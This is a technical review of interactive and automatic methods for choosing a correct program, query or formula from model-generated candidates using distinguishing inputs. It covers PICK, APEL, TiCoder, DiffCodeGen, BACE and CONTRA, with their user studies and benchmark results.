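These operators are easy to misuse. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate between English and LTL. Participants had the most trouble writing formulas from English descriptions. Two groups of students each got 47% of their formulas wrong, and researchers got 28% wrong. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found similar trouble in other groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024). Both studies produced formulas that participants had believed to be correct.

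Prasad and colleagues used those formulas as candidates. They took three descriptions from the earlier work and set them on a panel with a red, a green and a blue light:

- RedOnce: red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first (nine candidates).
- RedOnOff: red is on for zero or more states, then turns off and stays off (seven candidates).
- RedBlue: whenever red is on, blue is on then or at some later point (three candidates).

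Fifty Prolific participants each did all three problems, accepting or rejecting pictures of traces without seeing the formulas. The researchers did not expect them to know any LTL. The participants ended with the correct formula in 84 of 150 attempts (56.0%). In the 2022 study's data, 104 of 240 attempts at writing these formulas were correct (43.3%), as were 59 of 134 (44.0%) in the 2024 study's data.

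PICK helped most on RedOnce. A common wrong formula for it is F(r & X(G(!r))), where r means "red is on", & means "and" and ! means "not". This formula requires red to be on at some point and then stay off for good, but it doesn't limit what happens before that point, so red can come on five times and still satisfy it. In a 2024 study, Greenman and colleagues found this mistake in the answers of 14 people, including some connected with a research symposium on temporal logic. A PICK user who sees a trace with two red states can tell that it violates RedOnce by counting them.

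The researchers used a non-inferiority test to check whether the data could rule out that PICK's users did worse than the trained group by more than 10 percentage points. An ordinary significance test can miss a difference simply because the groups are too small, so finding "no significant difference" would not establish that the two groups were equally good. The non-inferiority test assumes that PICK's users fall short by the full 10 points, then calculates how probable a result at least as good as theirs would be. If that probability is very low, PICK's users count as non-inferior, although they could still be a few points worse. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

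The table gives the results Prasad and colleagues report for each problem, with an odds ratio for each comparison between PICK's users and the earlier participants. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and a ratio above 1 means PICK's users did better.

| Problem | Odds ratio, 2022 study | Non-inferior? | Odds ratio, 2024 study | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
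| RedOnce | 6.27 | Yes | 6.38 | Yes |
| RedOnOff | 1.64 | Yes | 1.18 | Inconclusive |
| RedBlue | 0.47 | Inconclusive | 0.64 | Inconclusive |

Only the RedOnce differences are significant in the ordinary sense. On RedBlue, PICK's users did worse than both earlier groups, though not significantly. The non-inferiority test against the 2022 study gave a p-value of .75 on that problem. A p-value above .5 means that the observed shortfall was larger than the test's margin, so PICK's users scored more than 10 points below the trained participants.

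With all three problems combined, PICK's users were clearly non-inferior to both earlier groups. But much of this result comes from RedOnce, and the combined test treats 150 attempts by 50 people as if 150 different people had made them. Prasad and colleagues write that the groups are comparable on two of the three problems individually, but for RedOnOff this is true of only one of the two earlier groups.

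"Trained" also needs some qualification. In Greenman and colleagues' 2022 study, 29 researchers wrote 58 formulas in total across all the questions, so at least three-quarters of the 240 attempts must have come from students on a logic course. In the 2024 study, the RedOnOff question was given only to students on an embedded-systems course, who had their first LTL homework before any lecture on the subject. Greenman and colleagues call these students novices. A comparison with experienced researchers alone might well favour PICK less.

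The groups also did different tasks. The earlier participants wrote a formula from scratch, while PICK's users judged whether traces fitted an English sentence, and the correct formula was always among the candidates. The study therefore supports the claim that people without training can reach a correct formula by judging traces about as often as people with some training do by writing one, and far more often on one problem. It doesn't measure how much training matters to someone using PICK. Measuring that would require trained people to use the tool on the same candidates, or to choose a formula from the list.

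### Errors, time and untested conditions

Even with clear descriptions, PICK's users got the wrong outcome about a third of the time on the four regex problems. Average accuracy rose from 40% with only the list of candidates to 63.5% with PICK and a visible list, and to 70% with PICK and a hidden list. Prasad and colleagues suggest that developers who need the result may take more time over each example and notice finer distinctions than paid participants do. That seems plausible, but such developers would presumably read a list of candidates more carefully too.

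The studies don't show how much more time people spend to get the extra accuracy. Prolific records how long people take, but the researchers left these figures out because they couldn't tell whether participants had stopped to do something else. Judging examples almost certainly takes more effort than picking from a list, since people in the LTL study typically judged 8 to 13 traces per problem. Part of PICK's advantage may therefore come from the added attention. The gap might have been smaller if the people picking from a list had spent as long reading the candidates, or had been able to test their own strings.

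Participants in the access-control study didn't have to wait for PICK either, because the researchers had computed the requests in advance. The researchers acknowledge that this made the experience more pleasant than it would have been with their slow prototype.

The researchers kept the policies small so as not to overwhelm readers. They argue that larger policies would only strengthen the case for PICK, because nobody can meaningfully compare several alternatives that are each hundreds of lines long. This is convincing about the difficulty of reading the candidates, but PICK's users also have to judge each request against what they want the policy to do, and that is harder to keep in mind when it involves dozens of roles and exceptions. We can't tell from these studies which effect is larger.

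Some participants may have asked a language model for help. Unusually short completion times in a pilot had made the researchers suspect this, so they presented policies and traces as images to make copying harder. They say that if participants did get such help, the high error rates would make the need for a tool like PICK even clearer.

The researchers also left out badly worded requests. They argue that whether a request is unclear depends on who reads it, and that deliberately unclear requests might not have made sense to participants. That is a fair reason not to invent such requests, but participants could have brought their own. A study could let each person decide what counts as a valid filepath, for example, and then check whether the selected regex agrees with that decision on new strings. This would better reflect the reason for asking a person, which is to find out what they want.

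Finally, the studies compared PICK only with unaided reading. The closest existing tool is REGAE, which builds regexes from the user's examples and, on request, provides strings that distinguish two of those regexes. Prasad and colleagues consider a direct comparison ill-defined because REGAE's users have to construct examples and inspect regexes, while PICK's users can simply judge the strings they see. A comparison would be awkward but possible. Both tools produce a regex, so researchers could give two groups the same description and check which group's regexes are right more often.

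## APEL: non-programmers choose between database query results

An SQL query describes which data to fetch from a database's tables. For example, `SELECT name FROM students WHERE age < 20` lists the names of all students under 20. Unlike PICK, APEL works with such queries, and it makes the tables small enough for a person to check.

Unlike PICK, APEL is also meant to produce training data. Training a model to write SQL takes many questions paired with correct queries, and experts who can write those queries are expensive, so Zhong and colleagues designed APEL to let non-programmers produce the pairs. These annotators judge questions that somebody else wrote. Several annotators can work on the same question, which helps catch careless mistakes, but if the wording is unclear, none of them knows what the writer meant.

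### From a question to a small database

APEL first gets candidate queries from a language model. Zhong and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021, and prompted it with a few examples. Each candidate comes with a prior probability, the model's estimate of how likely that candidate is to be the target, made before anyone has answered.

APEL then looks for a distinguishing input, which here is a whole database. It runs the candidates on that database and shows the annotator the question, the tables and the different results. The annotator picks the result that answers the question and never sees a query.

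The databases that come with the study's questions hold about 30,000 records on average, too many to read, so APEL builds smaller ones. It starts from larger databases filled with random values and removes rows as long as the results still distinguish the candidate queries. Zhong and colleagues also tried to keep the contents natural, since strange entries are harder to judge. Annotators saw about two databases per question, with an average of nine records each.

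### How much an answer is expected to reveal

Many small databases could distinguish some of the candidates, so APEL compares these databases by expected information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is the target.

Suppose a library has a table of loans, and someone asks, "How many members borrowed a book in 2025?" A model returns four candidates:

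| Candidate | Query | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT member) FROM loans WHERE year = 2025` | 0.5 |
| B | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM loans WHERE year = 2025` | 0.25 |
| C | `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT book) FROM loans WHERE year = 2025` | 0.125 |
| D | `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT member) FROM loans WHERE year >= 2025` | 0.125 |

A counts each member once. B counts loans, so a member with three loans counts three times. C counts different books, and D also includes members who borrowed something after 2025. An annotator might see this database:

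| Loan | Member | Book | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Dracula | 2025 |
| 2 | Ana | Dracula | 2025 |
| 3 | Ana | Middlemarch | 2025 |
| 4 | Ben | Dracula | 2026 |

A returns 1, B returns 3, and both C and D return 2. The annotator chooses between 1, 2 and 3.

Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. Its formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each candidate and the sum runs over all candidates. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The four priors have an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

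The expected information gain is this entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each answer weighted by its probability. We assume for now that the annotator is an oracle, meaning someone who is always right. With probability 0.5 the answer is 1, which leaves only A and zero entropy. With probability 0.25 the answer is 3, which leaves only B and again zero entropy. With probability 0.25 the answer is 2, which leaves C and D equally likely, so the entropy is one bit. The average is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 bits, and the expected information gain is 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.5 bits.

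A database with only loan 1 would provide no information, because every candidate returns 1. Adding two rows for 2026 loans to two new members would make D return 4. This would distinguish all four candidates and raise the information gain to 1.75 bits, but the annotator would have to read six rows instead of four for an extra quarter of a bit. APEL has to balance information against reading effort for every question.

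### Updating on answers that may be wrong

Annotators are not oracles, and APEL allows for this by using Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities. It multiplies each candidate's current probability by the probability that an annotator would have given this answer if that candidate were the target:

new probability of *s* ∝ old probability of *s* × P(answer | *s* is the target)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing all the products by their total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

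Suppose, for illustration, that annotators pick the right result 90% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 5% of the time. The target is A, but the annotator counts rows instead of members and answers 3. A's product is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and B's is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. C and D each get 0.125 × 0.05 = 0.00625. B now has a probability of about 86%, and A has fallen to under 10%.

Suppose the annotator then sees two more databases, each with three results to choose from, and both times correctly picks the result that only A produces.

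| Candidate | Prior | After the mistake | After one right answer | After two right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9.5% | 65.5% | 97.2% |
| B | 25% | 85.7% | 32.7% | 2.7% |
| C | 12.5% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| D | 12.5% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

A tool that eliminated candidates on the first contradiction would have permanently removed A after the mistake. PICK, which counts votes, would have kept A after one such mistake but removed it after two. APEL has no fixed limit on the number of mistakes, because any candidate can recover if enough later answers support it.

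The drawback is that the tool needs an estimate of how often people err. If the estimate is too low, a single mistake affects the result too much, and if it is too high, the tool asks more questions than it needs. Fallible answers also provide less information. At the error rates above, the library question has an expected gain of about 0.95 bits instead of 1.5.

Multiplying the probabilities this way also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent. If three annotators misread a question in the same way, the rule counts their answers as three separate pieces of evidence and gives the wrong query a probability close to 1.

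### The annotation study

Zhong and colleagues tested APEL on Spider, a widely used collection of 10,181 questions about 200 databases, for which experts had already written the queries. Eleven non-programmers worked through 240 of the questions. APEL used their answers to select a query for each question, and 75% of these queries were correct, compared with 59% of Codex's first choices.

The original experts also scored 75%. Zhong and colleagues found that 61 of the experts' 240 queries needed correcting, even though these queries had been used as the standard for judging other people's systems. People who could not read SQL had picked queries about as accurately as experts had written them, although with a sample of this size, either group could be several points better than the other.

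The mistakes in the expert queries were subtle, and several kinds came up:

- Ties. For "Who is the youngest person?", the expert query sorted people by age and returned the first one. If two people share the lowest age, it leaves one out, and annotators preferred a query that returns both.
- Missing zeros. A query that was supposed to list each singer with their number of concerts combined two tables in a way that dropped singers who had never given one.
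- Values that don't match exactly. A query for countries with a republican government looked for the word "Republic" alone, so it missed those listed as "Federal Republic".
- Missing information. One question asked which recording company was founded first, but the table only recorded when orchestras were founded. The expert query returned the company of the oldest orchestra.

A small database can expose the first three errors, since two people of the same age, or one singer without concerts, are enough to make the results differ. The fourth is harder for APEL because the right response is that the database can't answer the question, and APEL had no such option.

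Whether all of these count as errors depends partly on convention. An organisation might accept one name when there is a tie, as long as everyone knows the rule. The experts' 75% would be higher under a standard that allowed such shortcuts.

The study also included a simpler version of the method that eliminated contradicted candidates outright. Its accuracy was 67%, eight points lower than the full version's. The simpler version relied on one annotator per question, while the full version combined the answers of several, so the extra annotators, rather than the Bayesian update, may account for much of the difference.

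The figure for Codex is now dated. Zhong and colleagues first released the work in 2022 and published it at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2023. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCS* that by 2026 the best systems scored over 80% on Spider 2.0, a much harder successor to Spider. A current model would start well above 59% on the old questions and leave annotators less to improve. The finding about people should stay relevant longer, since it depends on how well they can judge a result in a small table.

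### Why SQL remains difficult

Prasad and colleagues left SQL out of PICK for two reasons. The first is that query containment is undecidable in general, meaning no procedure can always determine whether one query's results are included in another's on every possible database. They accept that a tool could relax the requirement to decide containment and still be better than taking the first query a model writes, and they cite APEL as an example.

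This objection seems manageable in practice. If APEL misses a difference that shows up only on a very unusual database, it may select the wrong query, but that query will nearly always return the same result as the right one. The error could matter a great deal in a payroll system, but much less for a one-off question.

Their second objection, that a person has to check a query's result against the tables, is more serious. The person has to look up the relevant rows, work out what the answer should be, and compare it with what the query returned. A real query can return thousands of rows, or a single total computed from a table too long to read.

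APEL builds a new database for each question, although Prasad and colleagues describe it as comparing candidates on a fixed one. Building a new one answers part of the objection, because nine records are easy enough to cross-check. But the annotator still has to do the checking, and not every calculation is easy, even on a small table.

APEL's annotators had this trouble with aggregates, which are values such as sums and averages that a query computes from many rows. Counting four loans is quick, but averaging several long numbers without a calculator is slow and error-prone. Having fewer rows helps less if the numbers in them are hard to calculate with. A tool could choose rounder numbers, or offer results far enough apart that a rough estimate would be enough, but it would then be harder to distinguish two candidates that differ only slightly.

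The annotators also had trouble with ambiguous questions. For example, "houses or apartments with more than one room" may or may not include one-room houses. A database can show how the two readings differ, but an annotator who didn't write the question can only guess which one the writer meant. This problem would largely disappear if APEL asked the person who needed the query.

### Later systems ask about the request or the query

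People often make unclear requests, even to human experts. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) cites a collection of 2,459 conversations in which users asked SQL experts for queries, and 31.9% of them included an instruction that needed clarifying. Systems from 2025 and 2026 try to clarify requests automatically, but most no longer rely on the person to judge results on a small database.

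Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, apply the same measure as APEL to parts of the query. In their example, the request "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales" has four candidate queries with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.922 bits. One of the less likely candidates also includes the marketing department. Asking about the department would reduce the entropy by 0.722 bits on average, to 1.2. The candidates also disagree about whether to include people who joined during 2020, with a total probability of 0.6 on one side and 0.4 on the other. Asking about the date is better because it would reduce the entropy by 0.971 bits on average.

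The system puts the choice in words, for example by asking whether "after 2020" includes 2020 itself. The user doesn't have to cross-check tables or work out averages, but does have to understand the distinction without a concrete example. A user who has misunderstood how the database records something also sees no query result that might reveal the mistake.

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on 290 Spider questions for which the model had no strongly preferred query. The final query returned the right result for 76.6% of them, compared with 73.4%, or about nine fewer, for a version that treated every option as equally likely when it chose what to ask. Using the model's probabilities to choose what to ask therefore helped only slightly. An oracle based on the dataset's correct queries answered the system's questions, and the system eliminated every candidate that contradicted those answers.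 Qiu and colleagues leave users who make mistakes to future work, so the test doesn't measure how well the method would handle the errors that APEL was designed to tolerate.

Comparing the text of queries can also waste the user's time by asking about differences between equivalent candidates. Chan and colleagues criticise Qiu's method for overlooking this. Their tool, PleaSQLarify, generates up to 50 queries, runs them on a test database and groups those with similar results. It then finds pieces of SQL typical of one group, such as a condition or a reference to a particular table, and asks whether the final query should contain them. In automated tests, it often took three to five questions to narrow the candidates to a set that behaved alike, fewer than with methods that skipped the grouping.

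PleaSQLarify also shows the query results, and in a study with twelve people it helped participants notice interpretations of a request that they hadn't considered. But APEL's annotators could not have answered its questions, which are about pieces of code. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such questions mainly suit people who know SQL.

Other tools ask the user questions before generating any query. *AmbiSQL* (2025) presents a system that looks for ambiguous phrases in the request, asks the user about each one and rewrites the request to include the answers. It then checks the new version for further ambiguities before passing it to a model that writes the SQL. This avoids comparing queries, but the system can ask only about the ambiguities it detects.

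Ambiguous phrases are hard to notice. Hu and colleagues built 311 test tasks from 101 ambiguous questions about six real databases. For each ambiguous phrase, the system being tested could offer a list of possible meanings, or a slider for a vague quantity such as a "high" amount. A language model simulated the user and answered from a record of the intended meaning.

| Model | Found every ambiguity and its readings | Correct result when told the intended reading | Correct result when it had to ask |
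|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 59.2% | 67.5% | 57.9% |
| gpt-6-sol | 40.8% | 74.6% | 51.8% |

The newer model, gpt-6-sol, was better at writing SQL once the user's meaning was clear, but it missed more of the ambiguities and produced fewer correct results overall. A model that writes better SQL therefore still needs good questions, and may not generate them.

Ambiguities show up in APEL as disagreements between the candidates, so it doesn't need a model to list them. This works only if the candidates cover the possible readings. A question with three ambiguous phrases and three readings of each has 27 combinations, and a short list of candidates could easily miss the intended one. In tests by Hu and colleagues using o4-mini, a method that wrote out whole interpretations got 28.9% of tasks right, compared with 42.4% for one that asked about each phrase separately. The two did about equally well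 on questions with a single ambiguity. Hu and colleagues didn't test APEL, but its candidates are also whole queries, so it would probably face the same difficulty.

They also treat ties differently from Zhong and colleagues. In their tests, they tell the model in advance whether to return everyone who shares first place, along with other conventions such as how to round numbers. Without these conventions, they argue, almost every question would count as ambiguous. In a working tool, the user could set such preferences once, and the tool would then ask only about choices that differ from one request to the next.

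## Python functions: tests as questions, with and without a person to answer

As with SQL queries, no tool can fully compare every pair of Python functions. Lahiri and colleagues point out that mainstream programming languages lack a solver to compute a distinguishing input, so a tool has to guess inputs and run the candidates on them.

A guessed input may make no sense, such as −4 for a function that should return a real square root. A candidate may crash on it, or return different results on different runs if its output depends on chance or today's date. In TiCoder, a language model writes the tests and a person judges them. DiffCodeGen and BACE, two systems from 2026, also look for inputs on which the candidates disagree, but they choose a program without asking a person.

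### How TiCoder picks a test and uses the answer

TiCoder starts with a description of the function and its header, which gives its name and parameters. A model writes the candidates and, separately, a set of tests. In the simplest version, the prompt for the tests has a placeholder where the function's code would be, so the model writes the tests without seeing an implementation. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output.

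TiCoder then runs every test on every live candidate and asks about the test that splits them most evenly. If *P* candidates pass a test and *F* fail it, the test's score is

score = min(*P*, *F*) / max(*P*, *F*)

A score of 1 means the candidates split evenly, so either answer eliminates half of them, while a score of 0 means the test doesn't separate them.

Both TiCoder papers use a task that asks for a function to check whether a string contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The reference solution accepts exactly two sequences, though the description doesn't specify a number. Suppose a model returns three candidates. The loose one accepts capitals at the start and any number of sequences, the middle one accepts any number of lowercase sequences, and the strict one accepts exactly two.

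| Proposed test | Loose | Middle | Strict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"Aa_bb"` gives True | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1/2 |
| `"aa_bb_cc"` gives True | Pass | Pass | Fail | 1/2 |
| `"aa_bb"` gives True | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |

Someone who wants exactly two sequences rejects the second test, and doing so eliminates both the loose and middle candidates. Rejecting the first test would eliminate only the loose one. The two tests get the same score because the scoring method, unlike APEL's, doesn't estimate which answer is likelier.

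The first two tests are wrong for this person, but they make good questions because TiCoder only needs the model to suggest inputs on which the candidates differ, even if the outputs it gives are wrong. Wrong tests do more harm when TiCoder uses them without an answer. It ranks the remaining candidates by how many of the generated tests they pass. Before the person has answered any questions, the loose candidate ranks first because it passes all three.

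The person can answer yes, no or undefined. A yes eliminates the candidates that fail the test, and a no eliminates those that pass it. An undefined means the function doesn't have to handle that input, and eliminates no candidates. In a second version of TiCoder, a person who rejects a test can also supply the right output, which eliminates every candidate that returns anything else.

TiCoder can give a poor question a high score because it ignores crashes when it computes the score. In one example from *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, the highest-scoring test checked that a function returns 0 for an empty list. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, so the test scored 8/11, or 0.73. But the reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the simulated user answered "undefined" and the question eliminated no candidates.

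TiCoder returns the approved tests along with the code, so a developer can rerun them after later changes. PICK's votes could serve the same purpose, but Python developers already keep tests of this kind.

### Fifteen programmers and five functions

Fakhoury and colleagues had 15 programmers try TiCoder. Each did three short tasks, one with a plain list of five functions, one by judging tests and one by writing the outputs of tests. GPT-3.5 wrote four of the five functions, all faulty, and the fifth was the correct solution from the benchmark. In the two TiCoder conditions, participants answered two tests per task, and correct answers shortened the list to three or four functions. They then chose a function or said that none was correct. They could run the code but not edit it.

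| Measure | List only | Judging tests | Writing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Self-reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Participants were significantly more accurate than with the plain list only when they judged tests (p = 0.001). They reported significantly less mental load with both TiCoder versions, and the differences in time were not significant.

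The gain in accuracy is large, but the setting suited TiCoder. The researchers chose tests that each caught one or two of the faulty functions, and the correct function was always on the initial list. The sample was also small, with only 15 participants. Lahiri later described them as professional developers, but the study's table lists nine as academics. Unlike PICK's users, they still had to read code at the end, because the tests left several functions to choose from. So the study measures how well tests support code review, but doesn't show whether they could replace it.

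One task shows why writing outputs was harder. The task was to find the smallest number, counting up from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the right answer is 0. Everyone shown 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to write the output themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the test had proposed it, so recognising a right answer may be easier than catching a plausible wrong one.

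Unlike PICK, TiCoder has an elimination threshold of one, so a single wrong answer on a distinguishing input eliminates the target. Fakhoury and colleagues call wrong answers a critical risk and say people must be able to skip a test.

### Larger gains with a simulated user

To test TiCoder on more tasks, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the person with an oracle that took its answers from each task's reference solution. They used two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP (427 tasks) and HumanEval (164). Each model wrote 100 candidates and 50 tests per task. The table shows the percentage of MBPP tasks solved by three of the seven models. The first column is for a program picked at random, the next three are for TiCoder's top-ranked program, and the last is the percentage of tasks with at least one correct candidate.

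| Model | Random candidate | One yes-or-no question | Five yes-or-no questions | Five questions with outputs | Any of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 14.9 | 28.6 | 53.7 | 66.6 | 69.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.2 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4-32k | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 85.8 | 87.4 |

The last column is a ceiling, because TiCoder can only choose among the candidates it has. When an oracle supplied the outputs, TiCoder nearly reached this ceiling after five questions. For GPT-4-32k, most of the improvement came from the first question.

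The paper reports an average improvement of about 46 percentage points within five questions, but the gains in its results table average 33.5 points across all seven models and both collections, even for the better version of TiCoder. Some of this gain may come from the automatic ranking, since the paper compares a random candidate with the top-ranked one.

These models date from 2022 to 2024. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) notes that current models score almost perfectly on HumanEval, though the tasks may have been in their training data. A current model would leave much less room for improvement on these benchmarks. The benchmarks also can't measure what TiCoder contributes when a request has several acceptable readings, because each task counts only its reference solution as correct.

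In the simulation, where an oracle always answers correctly, asking for the output worked better than asking for a yes-or-no answer for every model. In the user study, people did better with yes-or-no answers, 84% against 64%, although the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. An automated test that assumes perfect answers can therefore favour questions that people are more likely to get wrong.

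### DiffCodeGen lets the largest group decide

If most candidates agree, a tool could take the majority's behaviour without asking a person. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiffCodeGen, which is built on this idea. It finds inputs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches and generates more inputs from those that reach new parts, so it can find rare branches that purely random inputs would miss.

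The procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes 18 candidates.
2. DiffCodeGen picks one of them and fuzzes it for a minute to collect inputs.
3. It runs all the candidates on those inputs. The distance between two candidates is the fraction of inputs on which their results differ.
4. It divides the candidates into two groups with similar behaviour. From the larger group, it returns the candidate with the smallest total distance to the others.

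The fuzzer follows only the branches of the candidate it is fuzzing. If another candidate has a special case for lists of exactly seven items, nothing directs the fuzzer to try one. He and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of candidate could affect the inputs, but expect the effect to be small.

On one edition of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition problems, DiffCodeGen raised accuracy from 40.9% to 54.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 88.5% to 91.2% for GPT-5-nano. To select a program, it calls a language model again only to write a short piece of code that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to some functions. With GPT-4o-mini, a full run took 22 minutes, compared with 9.9 hours for a method that has a model write the inputs.

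Splitting the candidates into two groups added little. For GPT-4.1-nano, returning the most central of all 18 candidates solved 53.4% of the 511 problems, and grouping them first solved 54.4%, about five more problems.

The majority can also be wrong when a task has only one correct behaviour. On a newer edition, He and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, score GPT-4.1-nano's candidates. Choosing by these scores solved 50.9% of the problems, while DiffCodeGen's grouping solved 46.4%, so for some problems a correct candidate must have lost to the majority.

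In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in decompilation, the reconstruction of source code from a compiled program. In one of their settings, 92.7% of the tasks had a correct version among 100 candidates. Picking at random solved about 68%, and picking the candidate that agreed best with the others solved 71.6%. On another benchmark, a selector that used the candidates' behaviour when run reached 86.3%, close to the best possible result. Agreement between candidates therefore seems to be a much better guide to the correct program when the tool has run them, though it still isn't proof.

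### BACE treats tests as unreliable witnesses

BACE also leaves the decision to the software, but doesn't simply follow the majority. It keeps a set of programs and a set of model-written tests, and gives each program and test a probability of being correct. Over ten rounds, a model repairs, combines and rewrites the programs and tests, so BACE can produce a correct program that wasn't in the initial set.

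The probabilities change according to which programs pass which tests. Suppose BACE gives a test probability *b* of being valid. When a program passes the test, BACE multiplies the program's odds of being correct by

(*b* + α(1 − *b*)) / (β*b* + γ(1 − *b*))

The top line is the probability that a correct program passes. BACE assumes that a correct program always passes a valid test and passes a faulty one with probability α. The bottom line is the same probability for an incorrect program, which passes a valid test with probability β and a faulty one with probability γ. Silva and Perera set α, β and γ to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25.

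At those settings, passing a test with *b* = 0.9 multiplies a program's odds by about 4.4, and failing it divides them by about 9. Passing a new test with *b* = 0.2 multiplies the odds by only 1.17, and failing it hardly lowers them. BACE can shrink these updates so that early results don't count too much. It updates the tests in the same way, so a test gains credibility when credible programs pass it.

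Programs and tests could confirm each other's mistakes under these rules. To prevent this, BACE relies on the one to three examples that come with each problem, which it treats as certainly valid. A program that fails one of them gets a probability of zero.

When two programs have passed and failed exactly the same tests, BACE looks for an input on which their outputs differ. It gives a model both programs and the tests they pass, and the model writes a short script that generates random inputs likely to separate them. BACE then runs both programs on these inputs. If one returns 3 and the other 4, it adds a test that expects 3 and another that expects 4, at most one of which can be valid. TiCoder would ask the person to choose between them, whereas BACE uses the other programs' results to update the probabilities.

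Silva and Perera tested BACE on 80 LiveCodeBench problems, averaging three runs. GPT-5-mini solved 45.0% on its own and 66.7% with BACE, and the larger open model GPT-OSS-120b went from 57.5% to 72.5%. CodeSIM, the best competing system, reached 64.2% and 67.5% with the same two models. BACE clearly improves on using the model alone, but its lead over CodeSIM with GPT-5-mini is two problems, less than the variation between runs.

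The contribution of the search for distinguishing inputs is less clear. On the 37 hardest problems, GPT-OSS-120b solved 44.1% when BACE improved the programs against a fixed set of tests and 49.6% when BACE improved the tests too. The difference is again about two problems, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the distinguishing inputs from that of the other changes to the tests.

### Majorities and ambiguous requests

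The results support choosing a program without asking a person when a task has one correct behaviour and the candidates differ because some contain accidental bugs. Asking someone to choose among 18 solutions to a competition problem would waste their time if software could do it in a minute. Automatic selection is also reasonable before asking a person, since it could discard candidates that crash on ordinary inputs.

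He and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead DiffCodeGen to choose a wrong program confidently. Suppose 15 of 18 candidates for "remove duplicates" keep one copy of each number, and three drop every number that occurs more than once. DiffCodeGen would return one of the 15, even if the person meant the other reading. The researchers argue that the majority is right for the vast majority of tasks, but their evidence comes from competition problems, whose writers try to leave only one reading.

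BACE can do better here if its examples rule out one of the readings. The example 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 → 1, 2, 3, 4 would eliminate the second reading, but 1, 2, 3 → 1, 2, 3 fits both. With only the latter, BACE could find a distinguishing input and still have no evidence about which reading the person wants. Its examples are answers that the problem's author gave in advance, and Silva and Perera leave running BACE without them to future work.

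Disagreement between candidates is also an unreliable sign that a request is ambiguous, because bugs cause disagreement too. A model may also read an ambiguous request the same way every time, and then comparing samples won't reveal the ambiguity, whether a majority or a person makes the final choice. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, cites work by Richter and Papadakis in which repeated samples converged on a single wrong interpretation in 18 to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Removing details from the requests made this up to 5.5 times as common.

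Using different models may help. Mitsui also cites a benchmark called Orchid, on which two programs written for an ambiguous request differed on 28% of inputs if they came from the same model and 57% if they came from different models. This supports PICK's option of sending a request to several models.

Model-written tests can also fail to reveal the ambiguity. Mitsui took 40 tasks, each with one point deliberately left undecided, and wrote two reference programs per task that differed only on that point. Three models wrote 600 test suites for these tasks, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that distinguished the two programs. TiCoder could run every test in such a suite without finding a question to ask about that point.

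### Clarifying questions in words

Some systems ask about the request itself. ClarifyGPT, an earlier tool, samples several programs and runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, a model compares the programs and writes a question about the difference, such as "Should the result keep one copy of a repeated number?" The person answers in words, and a model writes a new program from the clarified request. The person isn't limited to the existing candidates, but the model may misinterpret the answer. TiCoder instead checks its candidates against an answer by running them.

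ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *CONTRA* on 419 requests with missing details and 80 complete ones, using four models from 2025 and 2026. Annotators had listed the questions each incomplete request called for. Each method could ask up to five questions per task, and GPT-4o judged which ones matched the list. Precision is the share of a method's questions that matched a listed question it hadn't already covered, and recall is the share of listed questions it asked.

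| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

Fang and colleagues explain that disagreement between samples can come from coding errors even when the request is clear. Their method, CONTRA, starts with possible questions instead. A model lists them, each with two plausible answers, and drops any that are irrelevant or already settled by the request. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that follow the first answer and three that follow the second. CONTRA runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question if, on some input, at least two programs in each group give the same result and that result differs between the groups. Before each turn, the model also checks whether earlier answers have made a question unnecessary.

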